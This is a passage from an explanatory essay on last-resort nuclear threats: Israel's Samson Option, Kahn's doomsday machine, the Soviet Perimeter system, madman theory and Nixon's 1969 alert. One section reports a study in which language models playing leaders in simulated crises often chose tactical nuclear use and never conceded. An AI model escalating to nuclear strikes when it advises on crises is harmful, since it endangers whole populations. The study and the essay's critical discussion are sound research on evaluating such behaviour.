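Cohen objects that the minutes for 8 October do not mention nuclear weapons. This is a weak argument, because the minutes for 7 October also omit Dayan's proposal, which he made after the note-taker had left. Cohen also notes that Israel's leaders began 8 October hopeful about a counter-attack planned for that day, so it would be surprising if they had prepared for total collapse that morning. Freier publicly denied Hersh's account, and so did Yuval Ne'eman, who handled strategic communications with the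 Americans for Dayan. But both men were bound to secrecy, and Freier would not say which details were wrong.

The best evidence for some kind of alert comes from William Quandt, who worked on the Middle East at the US National Security Council during the war. He confirmed in 1991 that the Americans had detected signs that Israel had put its Jericho missiles on alert. He did not mention warheads, and Cohen thinks the Jericho was not yet ready to carry nuclear ones. Israel may well have moved its missiles, perhaps hoping the Americans would notice, but no published document or named witness shows that Meir armed nuclear bombs.

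### Three meanings of "Samson"

Writers use the name "Samson Option" for a demonstration explosion, a nuclear attack on an invading army, and revenge after defeat, though these would have very different effects.

The evidence is strongest for proposals to stage a nuclear demonstration. Named witnesses described such proposals from 1967 and 1973, and Tzur partly confirmed the first. Both were meant to make the enemy stop while Israel still existed. Cohen points out that a demonstration might have made Israel look defeated, started a regional arms race and brought international demands for Israel to disarm.

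Attacking an invading army with nuclear weapons would be a military use of them, and it might save the state. In *Crossing the Threshold*, Cohen writes that Israelis in 1967 had to think about when their leaders might consider using the new devices, and that they imagined the army collapsing or Egyptian missiles with chemical warheads falling on Israeli cities. The main claims about 1973 are in *Time* and Hersh's book. No Israeli order to bomb an invading army with nuclear weapons has been published, and no identified participant has described one, although a nuclear-armed government could plausibly consider bombing tank columns on their way to its capital.

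The biblical name implies revenge after defeat, which is the purpose with the least evidence behind it. People who believe in it often cite the Israeli military historian Martin van Creveld, whom the journalist David Hirst quoted in 2003 as saying that Israel could take the world down with it. Van Creveld was an academic and did not speak for the government. Analysts believe that Israel can launch nuclear weapons from submarines, even after its cities were destroyed. This would make revenge possible, but it does not show that anyone has planned for revenge, because a state that only wants to deter a nuclear attack also needs weapons that would survive one.

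All nuclear-armed states suggest that they might answer a nuclear attack with nuclear weapons. The Samson Option attracts more attention because Israel might also use it against an enemy that was winning with tanks and conventional missiles.

### Beres's case for the threat

Louis René Beres, an American political scientist, argues in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point that the Samson Option should exist to prevent a war, as "deterrence ex ante, not revenge ex post". He rejects the part of the biblical comparison in which Samson dies, because the option is meant to preserve Israel.

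Beres wants Israel to make its preparations more visible. He thinks potential attackers should believe that they would lose their cities, that Israel's weapons would survive a first strike, and that its leaders might be willing to take existential risks. A private group that advised Prime Minister Ariel Sharon had also recommended aiming at cities. Beres limits the threat to attacks that endanger the country's existence, such as nuclear, biological or very large conventional ones, because no enemy would believe such a threat over a border raid.

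Beres concedes that the policy could backfire. If Israel seemed too irrational, a frightened enemy might attack first to try to destroy Israel's weapons. He also suggests that visible last-resort preparations could make Israeli leaders more willing to launch conventional pre-emptive strikes, since they would expect less retaliation. He counts this as an advantage, but it would give Israel's neighbours another reason to be nervous. Disclosing part of the arsenal would also weaken the opacity that has spared Israel much foreign pressure.

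International law is another difficulty. In 1996 the International Court of Justice could not decide whether a state whose survival was at stake could lawfully use nuclear weapons, but it held that any use must comply with humanitarian law, which forbids making civilians the target. An Israeli government might try to defend a nuclear strike on an armoured column in the desert under these rules, but it would have far more trouble defending the deliberate destruction of a city.

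The events of 1973 raise a more practical objection. Beres's argument depends on leaders being able to tell a terrible day from the end of the country, and a last resort is only as safe as that judgment. On 7 October, the second day of the war, Dayan thought Israel was fighting for its life. The other ministers in the room largely agreed, and it was Meir's caution, not Dayan's judgment, that ruled out the nuclear option. Less than three weeks later, Israeli troops were across the Suez Canal and within artillery range of the outskirts of Damascus. In 1967, according to Laron, Yaakov gathered that several generals feared a chemical attack for which there was no evidence.

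### The debate in 2026

On a podcast on 13 March, two weeks into the Iran war, David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, urged the United States to look for a way out. He thought that if the fighting went on for weeks or months, Iranian attacks could destroy Israel, or large parts of it, and that Israel might then contemplate using a nuclear weapon (Ma, 2026, *Trump’s AI czar calls for U.S. to ‘get out’ of war*).

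Trump dismissed the idea three days later, saying "Israel would never do that" (News, *Trump says Israel would never use nuclear weapons*, 2026). He added that Sacks had not shared the assessment with him (Mediaite, *Trump Shoots Down Advisor's Claim Israel Might Nuke Iran*). Sacks does not seem to have been passing on intelligence, and Trump did not explain why he was certain.

Other commentators shared Sacks's worry. The political scientist John Mearsheimer, quoted in To Vima, said that Israelis would think about nuclear weapons if conventional means failed to deter Iran. Ted Postol, a missile expert and former Pentagon adviser, feared that Israel would use a nuclear weapon and that Iran would build its own within weeks and fire back. Mondo reported his remarks after an Iranian missile landed about five kilometres from the Dimona complex and wounded around 30 people. In July, Beres (2026)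 argued in *Narratives of an Israel-Iran nuclear confrontation* that Iran's drones and missiles might lead Israel to issue measured nuclear threats even if Iran had no bomb.

None of these people spoke for Israel. To Vima, citing the Israeli newspaper *Haaretz*, reported during the spring fighting that no Israeli official had raised the possible use of nuclear weapons. In November 2023, during an earlier war, Israel's heritage minister, Amichai Eliyahu, told a radio interviewer that dropping a nuclear bomb on Gaza was one possibility. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu disowned the remark and suspended him from cabinet meetings. Eliyahu had no part in running the war, so his comment is poor evidence of Israeli planning.

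In October 2026, Trump said that he would not use nuclear weapons against Iran (Benari, 2026, *Trump rules out nuclear strike on Iran*), a promise that covers only American weapons. On 24 November, Israel's caretaker defence minister, Israel Katz, claimed that Iran was developing chemical weapons, which Iran denies. A chemical attack on Israeli cities was one of the last-resort scenarios of 1967, but the response Katz described was a joint attack with American forces. Berman's *Amid politicized debate in US and Israel* quotes him as saying that the plans were ready and that Trump would decide. The same article reports that Israel's chief of staff saw no urgency to strike, so it seems unlikely that Israel was close to a last resort.

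### Last resorts that governments acknowledge

Russia, Britain and North Korea have all told the world more than Israel has about when they might use nuclear weapons in extremity.

Russia lowered its stated threshold for using nuclear weapons in 2024. Its June 2020 doctrine allowed nuclear use against a conventional attack that threatened the existence of the state. The version that Vladimir Putin approved on 19 November 2024 refers instead to a conventional attack on Russia or Belarus that creates a critical threat to sovereignty or territorial integrity. It also covers reliable warning of a massive launch of aircraft, missiles or drones across the border. These conditions could arise long before total defeat, but the doctrine permits the president to use nuclear weapons without requiring him to. Ukrainian troops were occupying part of Russia's Kursk region when Putin signed the document,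 and Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons.

France's published nuclear doctrine includes an idea similar to Shimshon. President Emmanuel Macron said in 2020 that if an enemy misjudged France's determination to protect its vital interests, France could deliver a single nuclear warning, which it would not repeat. Unlike Yaakov's plan, this is official policy, and France has the forces to follow the warning with a much larger attack.

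Each new British prime minister writes identical letters to the commanders of the country's four nuclear-armed submarines, at least one of which is always at sea. A commander opens the letter only if an attack has destroyed the government and killed everyone else authorised to give orders. By most accounts, the prime minister can tell the commander to retaliate, hold fire, use his own judgment or put himself under an ally's command. Officials destroy the letters unread when the prime minister leaves office.

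A letter ordering retaliation would come close to the vengeful reading of Samson, because by then retaliation could no longer protect anyone in Britain. But the letter may equally forbid retaliation, and because an enemy cannot find out which it orders, Britain's threat is the same either way. James Callaghan, prime minister in the late 1970s, later said he would have used the weapons if he had felt it necessary. Denis Healey, who had been a stand-in decision-maker in the 1960s, said he would not have retaliated.

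North Korea passed the most explicit of these rules in September 2022. Its law on nuclear forces requires a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately", under a plan decided in advance, if an enemy attack endangers the forces' command system. Another article allows nuclear use when the leadership judges that an attack on it, nuclear or not, is imminent. South Korea has openly planned to strike the North's leaders in a war, and the law appears to be an attempt to deter that. In 2023 North Korea wrote its nuclear build-up into the constitution.

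The North Korean law ties the country's fate to one person more closely than the other rules do, because an attack on Kim Jong Un alone might set off a nuclear war that few North Koreans could expect to survive. The law does not specify how an automatic strike would work. If it depends on pre-delegation, Kim's officers would have to choose after his death between carrying out the plan and trying to save themselves.

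## Doomsday machines and the problem of making a suicidal threat believable

North Korea's law calls for an automatic strike because a suicidal threat is hard to believe. A leader gains nothing by carrying out the threat once it has failed to deter an attack, so an attacker may decide that nobody will give the order.

Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist at the American research institute RAND, described the problem of making a suicidal threat believable in his 1960 book *On Thermonuclear War*. He wrote that "the nation does not destroy itself in cold blood" (quoted in Wohlstetter, 2010, *Herman Kahn*). A president whose anger cooled long enough for him to think would realise that he could not undo the damage, and revenge might then seem less sensible than making the best of a bad situation.

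Kahn thought the threat was even less believable if the enemy did something short of attacking the country itself. In a magazine article of the same year, he imagined the Soviets gradually increasing pressure on West Berlin. American negotiators would hint at something very violent but be afraid to spell it out, because no specific threat would be credible. He argued that the enemy would not believe a threat of mutual homicide even if the Americans meant it.

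A leader facing total defeat can make a suicidal threat more believably than a secure one, because he has less to lose personally. If he really prefers destruction to surrender, he only has to convince the enemy of that, and some leaders try to do so by cultivating a reputation for irrationality. But the enemy may believe the leader and still doubt that his officers would obey, because they might expect to survive a surrender. Many Germans responsible for factories and mines ignored the Nero Decree for much the same reason.

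### Schelling's two remedies

The economist Thomas Schelling proposed two ways around the problem in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) and *Arms and Influence* (1966). One is to bind oneself in advance. In Payne's summary of the argument in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), credibility depends partly on a leader's ability to communicate resolve and limit his own future options. A general who burns the bridge behind his army is worse off in one respect, because he can no longer retreat, but an enemy who was counting on that retreat and sees the smoke now has to expect a fight.

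Binding oneself to carry out a suicidal threat works only if the enemy learns of the commitment in time and believes it is irreversible. A leader who secretly keeps a way out has not bound himself, and a suspicious enemy may assume that every leader keeps one. The tactic can also go badly wrong if both sides commit to incompatible positions at the same moment.

Schelling's other remedy was the threat that leaves something to chance. He illustrated this with two mountaineers roped together near a cliff. Neither can credibly threaten to jump, because he would die too. But one of them can move closer to the edge, where the ground is loose, and his companion may give in before they both slip. In a crisis, a government can create a similar risk by sending warships through a blockade, where a nervous captain might open fire. The government only has to accept some risk of catastrophe, which an opponent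 will find easier to believe than a promise to cause one.

The risk has to be real, so a government that uses this method often enough will eventually cause the disaster it threatens. *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, Schelling's 1960 article on accidental war, calls for forces that can survive an attack and respond with care and control. A country with such forces has less reason to fire hastily on a doubtful warning.

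### Kahn's doomsday machine

In an excerpt from his book, reprinted as *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (Kahn, 2014), Kahn took the idea of self-binding to its limit. He imagined a device costing perhaps $10 billion whose only function was to destroy all human life. Its owners would bury it thousands of feet underground and connect it to a computer that received signals from hundreds of sensors across the United States. If five nuclear bombs exploded over the country, the computer would set off the device without giving anyone a chance to reconsider.

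A second version, the Doomsday-in-a-Hurry Machine, was supposed to prevent lesser offences as well. The Americans would publish a criminal code for the Soviets and give the computer enough information about world affairs to detect any violation. If it detected one, it would blow up the world. A third, the Homicide Pact Machine, would guarantee only that the two enemies destroyed each other. Kahn thought this one especially dangerous because some people no longer found the idea bizarre.

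According to Wohlstetter's summary of the book, Kahn wanted a deterrent to be frightening, inexorable (so that the enemy can't escape the punishment), persuasive, cheap, not prone to accident, and controllable. The doomsday machine does extremely well on the first three and might also be cheap. Daniel Ellsberg, who worked with Kahn at RAND, recalled in a text published by WTTW that Kahn thought he could design one within ten years, at relatively low cost. A country could keep the machine on its own territory and would not need missiles to deliver it.

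Kahn rejected the machine because it was not controllable enough. Even if it gave deterrence the best possible chance of working, he wrote, one still had to consider what would happen if deterrence failed. In that case the machine "kills too many people and kills them too automatically". Replacing the computer with a human would not solve the problem, since a few people would then hold the power of life and death over the world.

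Kahn also thought building a doomsday machine would provoke the enemy more than anything short of an attack. The Soviets would rush to build their own machine and publish their own code, and the first paragraph of each code would probably forbid the other side's machine. Neutral countries would have reason to object too. He estimated that perhaps two-thirds of the world's people felt the quarrel between the Americans and the Russians was not theirs.

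Kahn used the doomsday machine partly to criticise people who thought nuclear war would instantly and unstoppably lead to total destruction. He was surprised by how unanimously his audiences rejected the machine. He believed that most decision-makers would rather give way to the point of surrender, or live with a large risk of surprise attack, than buy one.

His main practical reason for thinking neither superpower would build the machine was that both were fairly satisfied with the world as it was. But he warned, in a passage Wohlstetter quotes, that a nation might become rich and technically advanced yet be "desperate or ambitious enough to gamble all". A government facing total defeat would be desperate in this sense, although it might no longer have the money or time to build such an elaborate machine.

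### How likely the device must be to fire

A threat does not have to be certain to deter. Suppose an attacker gains 10 by winning and loses 100 if the device fires. If he puts the chance of firing at p, he expects an attack to be worth

10(1 − p) − 100p = 10 − 110p.

This is negative when p is above 10/110, or about 9%. A potential attacker who thinks the device has a one in ten chance of firing should therefore not attack. Kahn similarly wrote that a small risk of utter destruction may deter nations better than certain but lesser damage.

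The threshold depends on what the attacker expects if he does nothing. If he would lose 20 by waiting, perhaps because his position is getting worse, he will attack unless he thinks the chance of firing is above 30/110, or about 27%. A desperate attacker is therefore harder to deter.

The risk of an accident grows the longer a doomsday machine is in service. If it has a 1% chance of firing by mistake each year, independently of other years, the chance of at least one accident is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%, within ten years and about 26% within thirty. Kahn used to ask people whether they would prefer a deterrent that no enemy could destroy but that carried a 1% risk of accidental war, or one that was safe from accidents but vulnerable to a clever attack. Most chose the second.

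Given the same figures, a leader who considers defeat as bad as the end of the world might choose differently. Suppose first that defeat is a loss of 20 to the owner, the device firing is a loss of 100, and the device deters every attack that would otherwise have defeated him. Over ten years, accidents cause him an average loss of about 9.6. The device is worth having only if he would otherwise have at least a 48% chance of being defeated in that time. For the leader who equates defeat with the end of the world, defeat is also a loss of 100, and the required chance falls to about 10%. His people may still consider defeat a loss of 20, which would give them good reason to stop him from acquiring the device.

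These numbers are all invented, and nobody could measure the real ones well. Engineers can test a fuse thousands of times, but they don't have decades of experience with a doomsday machine from which to estimate its yearly risk of accident.

### The Soviet Perimeter system

No government is known to have built Kahn's machine, but the Soviet Union built a somewhat similar system called Perimeter, or the Dead Hand. It was meant to launch Soviet missiles in retaliation if an American attack killed the country's leaders. Much of what outsiders know about it comes from David Hoffman's book *The Dead Hand* and an article by Nicholas Thompson in *Wired*, both published in 2009, and from Valery Yarynich, a Soviet colonel who worked on the system. According to West Hawaii Today (2012), Yarynich's job was to perfect a troubled, partly automatic design, and Perimeter went on combat duty in 1985.

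The Soviets had reason to worry about their command posts. According to the Institute for Security and Technology (2020), the missile forces' central post is in a bunker 30 metres underground near Moscow. From late 1983 the United States stationed Pershing II missiles in West Germany, and Soviet leaders feared that these could reach Moscow within minutes. In such a strike, the Soviet Union might have lost everyone with the authority to launch while most of its missiles were still in their silos.

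Murray summarises Hoffman's account of Soviet plans for nuclear retaliation in *Pairing AI and Nukes Will Lead to Our Autonomous Doomsday*. In the early 1980s, the Soviets considered a fully automatic system, in which a computer alone would order retaliation if the Kremlin's leaders were dead. The Soviets eventually deployed a system that left the decision to a small group of lower-ranking duty officers deep underground.

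The published accounts suggest roughly this sequence:

1. In a crisis, a senior official switched the system on.
2. Sensors looked for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. Beudot, in *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand*, lists seismic, light and pressure data.
3. If the sensors detected an attack, the system checked its links to the General Staff. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded*, it would shut down if the links still worked and no more signs of attack appeared for some time, probably between 15 minutes and an hour.
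4. If the links were dead, authority to launch passed to whoever was on duty in the bunker.
5. If they decided to retaliate, command missiles took off and broadcast launch codes to the surviving nuclear missiles, which could fire even if their own crews were dead.

The sensors, the communication checks and the final transmission were therefore automatic, but people had to turn the system on and order the launch. Accounts differ on how many people were on duty to give that order. Beudot describes three officers, while the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, summarising Thompson's article, refers to a single man with a launch button. The number matters because three officers might argue with one another or refuse together. IEEE Spectrum adds that the person on duty might be a minister sent there during the crisis or a 25-year-old just out of military academy.

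Perimeter was closer to pre-delegation than to a doomsday machine, because it gave subordinates authority over an existing arsenal. It also left the credibility problem unsolved, because the decision to retaliate passed to officers in a bunker who might have seen no point in it.

Keeping people in the system could also prevent a mistake. In 1983 Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, received repeated computer warnings of an American missile attack, judged them false and did not pass them on. Perimeter would probably not have reacted to that error, since it monitored for explosions on the ground, not approaching missiles. But a single real explosion during a crisis, followed by a communications failure, might have met its conditions.

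### Why keep a deterrent secret

In Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), the Soviets install a doomsday machine before telling anyone about it, and a rogue American commander sets off the chain of events that triggers it. Kubrick took the idea of the machine from Kahn. The joke is that a secret device cannot deter anyone. In the calculation above, secrecy leaves the attacker's estimate of p unchanged and does not reduce the risk of an accident.

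Perimeter was a secret too. According to Murray, the Soviets built it to guarantee retaliation, not to deter the Americans. This leaves open what purpose the retaliation would serve, because retaliation that nobody expects cannot prevent an attack.

Thompson's sources suggested a better reason for the silence. If Soviet leaders knew their missiles would still be launched after their deaths, they would feel less pressure to fire on an ambiguous warning. A leader with ten minutes to decide could switch Perimeter on and wait to see whether any bombs fell. On this view, the system was meant to restrain the Soviet leadership, and it could do that without the Americans knowing about it. The explanation makes strategic sense, but it comes from people looking back on their own work, and they had reason to present the system as a safety measure. Routine Soviet secrecy may also account for some of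 the silence.

Russian officials have spoken more openly about the system since then. In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces told a newspaper that Perimeter existed and was on duty. In July 2025 Dmitry Medvedev, a former president, alluded to the Dead Hand in an online quarrel with President Trump, who responded by announcing that he was moving two nuclear submarines. Outsiders still cannot verify the system's condition or how much of it is now automatic.

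### An American Dead Hand

In *America Needs a “Dead Hand”* (2019, reproduced by Air University), Lowther and McGiffin proposed that the United States consider a system of its own. They argued that Russian and Chinese hypersonic weapons, stealthy nuclear cruise missiles and military AI were reducing the time an American president would have to detect an attack, choose a response and send the orders. Their solution was an AI system that would detect an attack and direct a response from options decided in advance.

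A system designed to save minutes would be riskier than Perimeter in one important respect, because it might have to act on warnings like those Petrov received. Perimeter waited until it had detected explosions and lost contact with the leadership.

The proposal drew hostile responses. Field (2019), in *Strangelove redux*, described it as giving AI control of the launch button and pointed out its similarities to the Soviet system. O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, argued that an American Dead Hand should remain "a dead issue". Murray had already called for talks with Russia and China to prevent a return to this kind of planning. In September 2019 Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who ran the Pentagon's AI centre and generally favoured military AI, said that nuclear command was the one area where he hesitated.

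The most practical objection is that the United States already has submarines that could retaliate long after a surprise attack. A president therefore does not have to decide within minutes to preserve the country's ability to retaliate, although he may have to decide quickly if he wants to launch land-based missiles before they are hit. Later governments have moved away from the idea. The 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review promised to keep a human involved in all actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

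Payne cites survey experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) which suggest that people may find nuclear threats more credible when they are backed by automated systems, because humans have less control over them. This supports Schelling's argument about binding oneself, but it doesn't answer Kahn's objection that a threat can be entirely credible and still too dangerous to make.

### Nuclear crises between language models

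Kenneth Payne, of King's College London, tested how AI models handle such threats when they play the leaders. He had three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play 21 simulated crises, totalling 329 turns. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself. The two sides were nuclear-armed states loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960.

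On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intended action and then chose an action, which could differ from the one announced. Both sides moved at the same time. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to an all-out nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Nuclear-level actions carried a 5 to 15% risk of an accident, which escalated the chosen action by one to three steps. Only the side that had the accident was told it was unintended.

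At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and 76% reached threats of strategic nuclear attack. Claude used tactical weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. All-out attacks occurred only three times. Gemini chose one deliberately. In the other two, GPT-5.2 chose extreme but lesser actions, and the accident rule raised them to the maximum. Payne writes in some footnotes that GPT-5.2 chose all-out war, but he makes clear in the main text that it did not.

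Most threats failed. Payne counted 285 explicit conditional threats, and the opponent reduced its aggression on the next turn after only 27% of them. Believable threats did not reliably keep the peace either. When Claude played itself, each side rated the other's credibility highly, yet the game reached nuclear use by the fourth turn and was over by the seventh.

Eight of the 30 options involved giving something up, from a symbolic gesture to surrender, and no model ever chose one, even when it was losing. The mildest action the models took was returning their forces to their starting positions, which made up 6.9% of all choices.

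GPT-5.2 was much more aggressive in games with a deadline. Without one, it usually held back, used nuclear weapons in 17% of its games and lost all four of its games against the other models. With a deadline, it used nuclear weapons in every game and won six of eight. In one contest over mineral deposits, it was behind on the final turn, reasoned that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat", and won after choosing a limited nuclear strike. In another deadline game, Gemini declared that "we either win together or perish together" and threatened the enemy's cities.

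In the scenario closest to total defeat, the models were told that losing would mean the end of their government, the imprisonment or execution of its leaders and the subjugation of their people. On turn 19 of 20, GPT-5.2 was losing and chose a campaign of tactical nuclear strikes, which an accident turned into an all-out attack. But its instructions also included the statement that, faced with national annihilation, "all options must be considered", so it was partly following instructions when it considered nuclear weapons.

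The rules also rewarded escalation. The side that took the more aggressive action gained territory in proportion to how much more aggressive its action was, and enough territory won the game. Threats against cities had little effect until someone had used a nuclear weapon. An all-out attack ended the game in mutual destruction only if both sides chose it on the same turn. Nuclear war was therefore often a way to win, so the late strikes look like gambling for resurrection and are little evidence of spite. The game also stopped once a side had lost, so no model had to decide whether to carry out a threat after its defeat.

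Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistics and that newer models would soon replace the ones he tested. The scenarios also varied along with the deadlines, so he could not fully separate their effects. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), a later evaluation that cites his study, extends this kind of testing to proliferation and arms control. Such tests are useful to a government considering taking advice from a language model, because a model that seems restrained in one situation may not be in another.

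Payne's results are much weaker evidence about governments. Payne had no human players for comparison, and the models had learned from human writing that includes a great deal of Cold War strategy. The models also had no lives, families or cities to lose. Real leaders have made concessions under nuclear pressure. Nikita Khrushchev withdrew his missiles from Cuba in 1962, and Japan's leaders surrendered in 1945. A real leader's officers can also refuse an order, which nobody in Payne's game could do.

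## Madman theory and reputations for accepting catastrophe

A leader without an automatic device can still try to convince his enemy that he would give a suicidal order himself. Madman theory is the idea that a leader gains an advantage in bargaining by seeming willing to accept catastrophe. Machiavelli wrote in 1517 that pretending to be mad is sometimes very wise.

### From Ellsberg's lectures to Nixon

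Daniel Ellsberg, Kahn's colleague at RAND, worked out the theory in public lectures in Boston in March 1959. In one of them, reprinted as *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg, 1968), he described a game in which a victim either resists or complies, and a threatener either accepts that choice or punishes the victim. Punishing the victim usually hurts the threatener too, so he has to make the threat plausible.

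About two weeks later, Ellsberg lectured on "The Political Uses of Madness". *Revisiting the Madman Theory* (McManus 2019) recounts that Ellsberg described two kinds of mad blackmailer. One is so erratic that he seems "at least 1% likely to do anything", which may be enough if the victim will not tolerate even a small risk of war. The other is consistent and calculates correctly, but he wants things his opponent did not expect, or does not care what he would lose in a war. Schelling made a similar point in his books, using the example of mental patients who gain power over other people by threatening to harm themselves.

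Ellsberg also lectured to Henry Kissinger's seminar at Harvard, and Kissinger later became President Nixon's national security adviser. In History News Network's *Did Thomas C. Schelling Invent the Madman Theory?*, the historian Jeffrey Kimball says he does not think Nixon got the idea this way. He points out that Kissinger's 1957 book criticised deliberate ambiguity because it might encourage aggression, and thinks Kissinger changed his mind only when he worked for Nixon. Ellsberg told McManus that he had meant his theory as a warning about how America's enemies might behave.

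Nixon's models were politicians such as Khrushchev, whom he admired for a rashness that "scared the hell out of people". He had also been vice president under Eisenhower, who believed he had helped to end the Korean War in 1953 by threatening China with nuclear weapons. Eisenhower's belief was doubtful. In 1965 he told President Johnson that he had sent the warning through India's prime minister, but according to the historians Burr and Kimball (2015), State Department officials then searched the files and found only vaguer signals that the Americans might step up the fighting.

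The name "madman theory" comes from *The Ends of Power*, the 1978 memoir of H. R. Haldeman, Nixon's chief of staff. In it, Nixon says he wants the North Vietnamese to believe that he "might do anything to stop the war". He predicts that a hint about his temper and the nuclear button will bring their leader, Ho Chi Minh, to Paris within two days, begging for peace.

Haldeman's memoir is a poor source for anyone's exact words. John Ehrlichman, another former Nixon aide, noted in *Ehrlichman Reviews Haldeman* that the memoir's preface warned readers about imagined quotations. Ehrlichman had his own reputation to defend, but Time's *New Watergate tales from Nixon’s top aide provoke heated denials* also called Haldeman's story "badly flawed".

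Haldeman's memoir is the only source for the conversation and its famous phrase, but other documents confirm Nixon's policy. A White House paper of March 1969, published by Burr and Kimball, says that "we must worry the Soviets" with the possibility that the Americans were losing patience and might get out of control. In 1972, Kissinger told a defence official that Nixon's strategy was to "push so many chips into the pot" that the other side would think the Americans might be crazy.

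### The nuclear alert of October 1969

Nixon wanted to end the Vietnam War on favorable terms during his first year in office. In July 1969 he asked a French intermediary to take an unwritten warning to Hanoi that he would resort to "measures of great consequence and force" if the Paris peace talks had not produced a solution by 1 November.

Nixon's staff planned a mining and bombing campaign called Duck Hook. A September draft included nuclear strikes on three mountain passes between North Vietnam and Laos. Nixon abandoned the campaign in October. Protesters were planning large antiwar demonstrations for that month and the next, and Melvin Laird, the defence secretary, had told him that a similar plan by the military would not produce decisive results. Nixon ordered a secret nuclear alert instead.

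The alert ran from 13 to 30 October, according to Burr and Kimball. The air force stopped bomber training flights and put more armed bombers on standby. The navy sent as many missile submarines to sea as it could, moved warships in several oceans, and shadowed a Soviet merchant ship bound for Haiphong, North Vietnam's main port. In the last stage, code-named Giant Lance, B-52 bombers carrying nuclear weapons circled over eastern Alaska from 27 to 30 October. Writers often use that name for the whole alert.

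Burr and Kimball think Nixon wanted to frighten the Soviets into pressing North Vietnam for concessions. Their best evidence is Haldeman's diary, which is more reliable than his memoir because he wrote it at the time. His 17 October entry, quoted in *Nixon's Nuclear Ploy* (Burr and Kimball, 2002), records Kissinger telling him about signals around the world "to try to jar Soviets + NVN" (North Vietnam). The planners also told the military to look ready for anything on or about 1 November, the date in Nixon's warning.

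State Department historians with full access to the classified record were less certain. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Purpose of 1969 Nuclear Alert Remains a Mystery*, they thought Nixon might instead have wanted to deter the Soviets from attacking Chinese nuclear sites during a border conflict. The documents support the Vietnam explanation better, though Nixon could have had both aims.

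The Soviets noticed at least some of this activity, since their navy observed the American ships moving into the Gulf of Aden. But on 27 October the CIA reported no sign of "acute concern", and the memoirs of Soviet officials do not mention the alert. During the alert, the Soviet ambassador asked to meet Nixon. Kissinger hoped this would be a breakthrough on Vietnam, but Moscow kept its Vietnam policy and Hanoi kept its position in the talks. Nixon let 1 November pass without taking the measures he had threatened.

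The alert was a poor test of the theory because the Pentagon told commanders to do things the Soviets would notice but not find threatening, and this caution made it hard for Nixon to look unhinged. The Soviets also had to guess what Nixon wanted from them. Even General Earle Wheeler, the most senior American officer, wrote afterwards that he could not judge the operation's success because he did not know its objectives. The episode is good evidence that this signal failed, but it provides little evidence of what would have happened if the Soviets had believed Nixon was mad.

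The alert was also dangerous. An annual exercise that simulated orders to use nuclear weapons was due at the same time, and intelligence officials feared that the Soviets might intercept its messages while watching real bombers go on alert. Laird had the exercise cut back. *The Madman Nuclear Alert* (Sagan and Suri, 2003) calls the operation "the worst of all worlds" because it was both risky and ineffective. To some extent, Nixon also lost control of it. The paper found that officials fought, ignored or only partly obeyed some of his orders, while commanders carried out others more vigorously when it suited them.

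### Irrational, extreme or unpredictable

People who call a leader mad may mean that he doesn't weigh consequences, that he wants very unusual things, or that nobody can guess what he will do. These qualities don't always go together. A ruler who orders an air raid every time a foreign newspaper insults him is irrational but easy to predict. One who would rather see his capital burn than hand it over has extreme preferences, but he may pursue them rationally. A good poker player is unpredictable because he bluffs at random, which is a rational way to play.

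A leader who prefers destruction to defeat has extreme preferences, but he can still be rational and predictable. His threat is more convincing if he is both, because the enemy can then work out what he will do.

McManus classifies leaders by how their opponents expect them to behave, not by psychiatric diagnosis, since opponents act on what they believe. She distinguishes extreme preferences from failure to weigh consequences, and leaders who seem mad only about particular issues from those who seem mad about everything. She expects extreme preferences on a single issue to help most in bargaining. A leader who loses his temper only when provoked may also gain something, but a determined opponent may gamble that the outburst won't come. She expects a leader who seems mad about everything to do worse than a sane one.

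### The promise to stop

A threat works only if its target expects to be spared if he complies. Schelling observed that "One more step and I shoot" deters a man only if he believes he won't be shot if he stops. A reputation for madness makes a leader's threats more credible, but it can also make opponents doubt that he will hold back if they comply.

Suppose a country would lose 100 units of value in an attack and 20 by giving in to a demand. Let p be the chance of an attack if it refuses, and q the chance even if it gives in. Its average loss is then 100p if it refuses and 20 + 100q if it gives in, so it should give in only if p is greater than q by more than 0.2.

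This comparison of two leaders also uses invented numbers. The first seems fanatical about one province and reasonable about everything else, so p is 0.7 and q is 0.1. The expected loss is 70 from refusing him and 30 from giving in. The second seems eager to fight about everything, so p is 0.8 and q is 0.7. His threat is more believable than the first leader's, but the country should refuse him because the expected loss is 80 from refusing and 90 from giving in.

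Hitler benefited from seeming like the first kind of leader in 1938, when he demanded the Sudetenland, the German-speaking borderland of Czechoslovakia. Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister, called him "half mad" and was certain that refusal meant war. Hitler assured Chamberlain that the Sudetenland was his last territorial ambition in Europe, and Chamberlain hoped this was true. Britain and France gave way. In March 1939 German troops occupied Prague, which was not German-speaking. Few people in London still believed Hitler's promises after that, though his threats were as believable as before, and Britain soon pledged to defend Poland.

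Khrushchev had less success with his temper. In November 1958 he gave the Western powers six months to accept a new status for West Berlin. British officials who met him found him impulsive and were ready to make concessions, but Eisenhower was not, and Khrushchev withdrew the ultimatum in September 1959. By then, some Americans thought his moods were an act, including Nixon, who had met him in Moscow that July and later tried much the same tactic on Khrushchev's successors.

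Saddam Hussein in 2003 was closer to the second kind of leader. British intelligence analysts considered him a "judicious political calculator" with a great appetite for power and risk. McManus argues that a similar view of him helped persuade George W. Bush's administration that it had to remove him. If so, few promises from him would have satisfied the administration.

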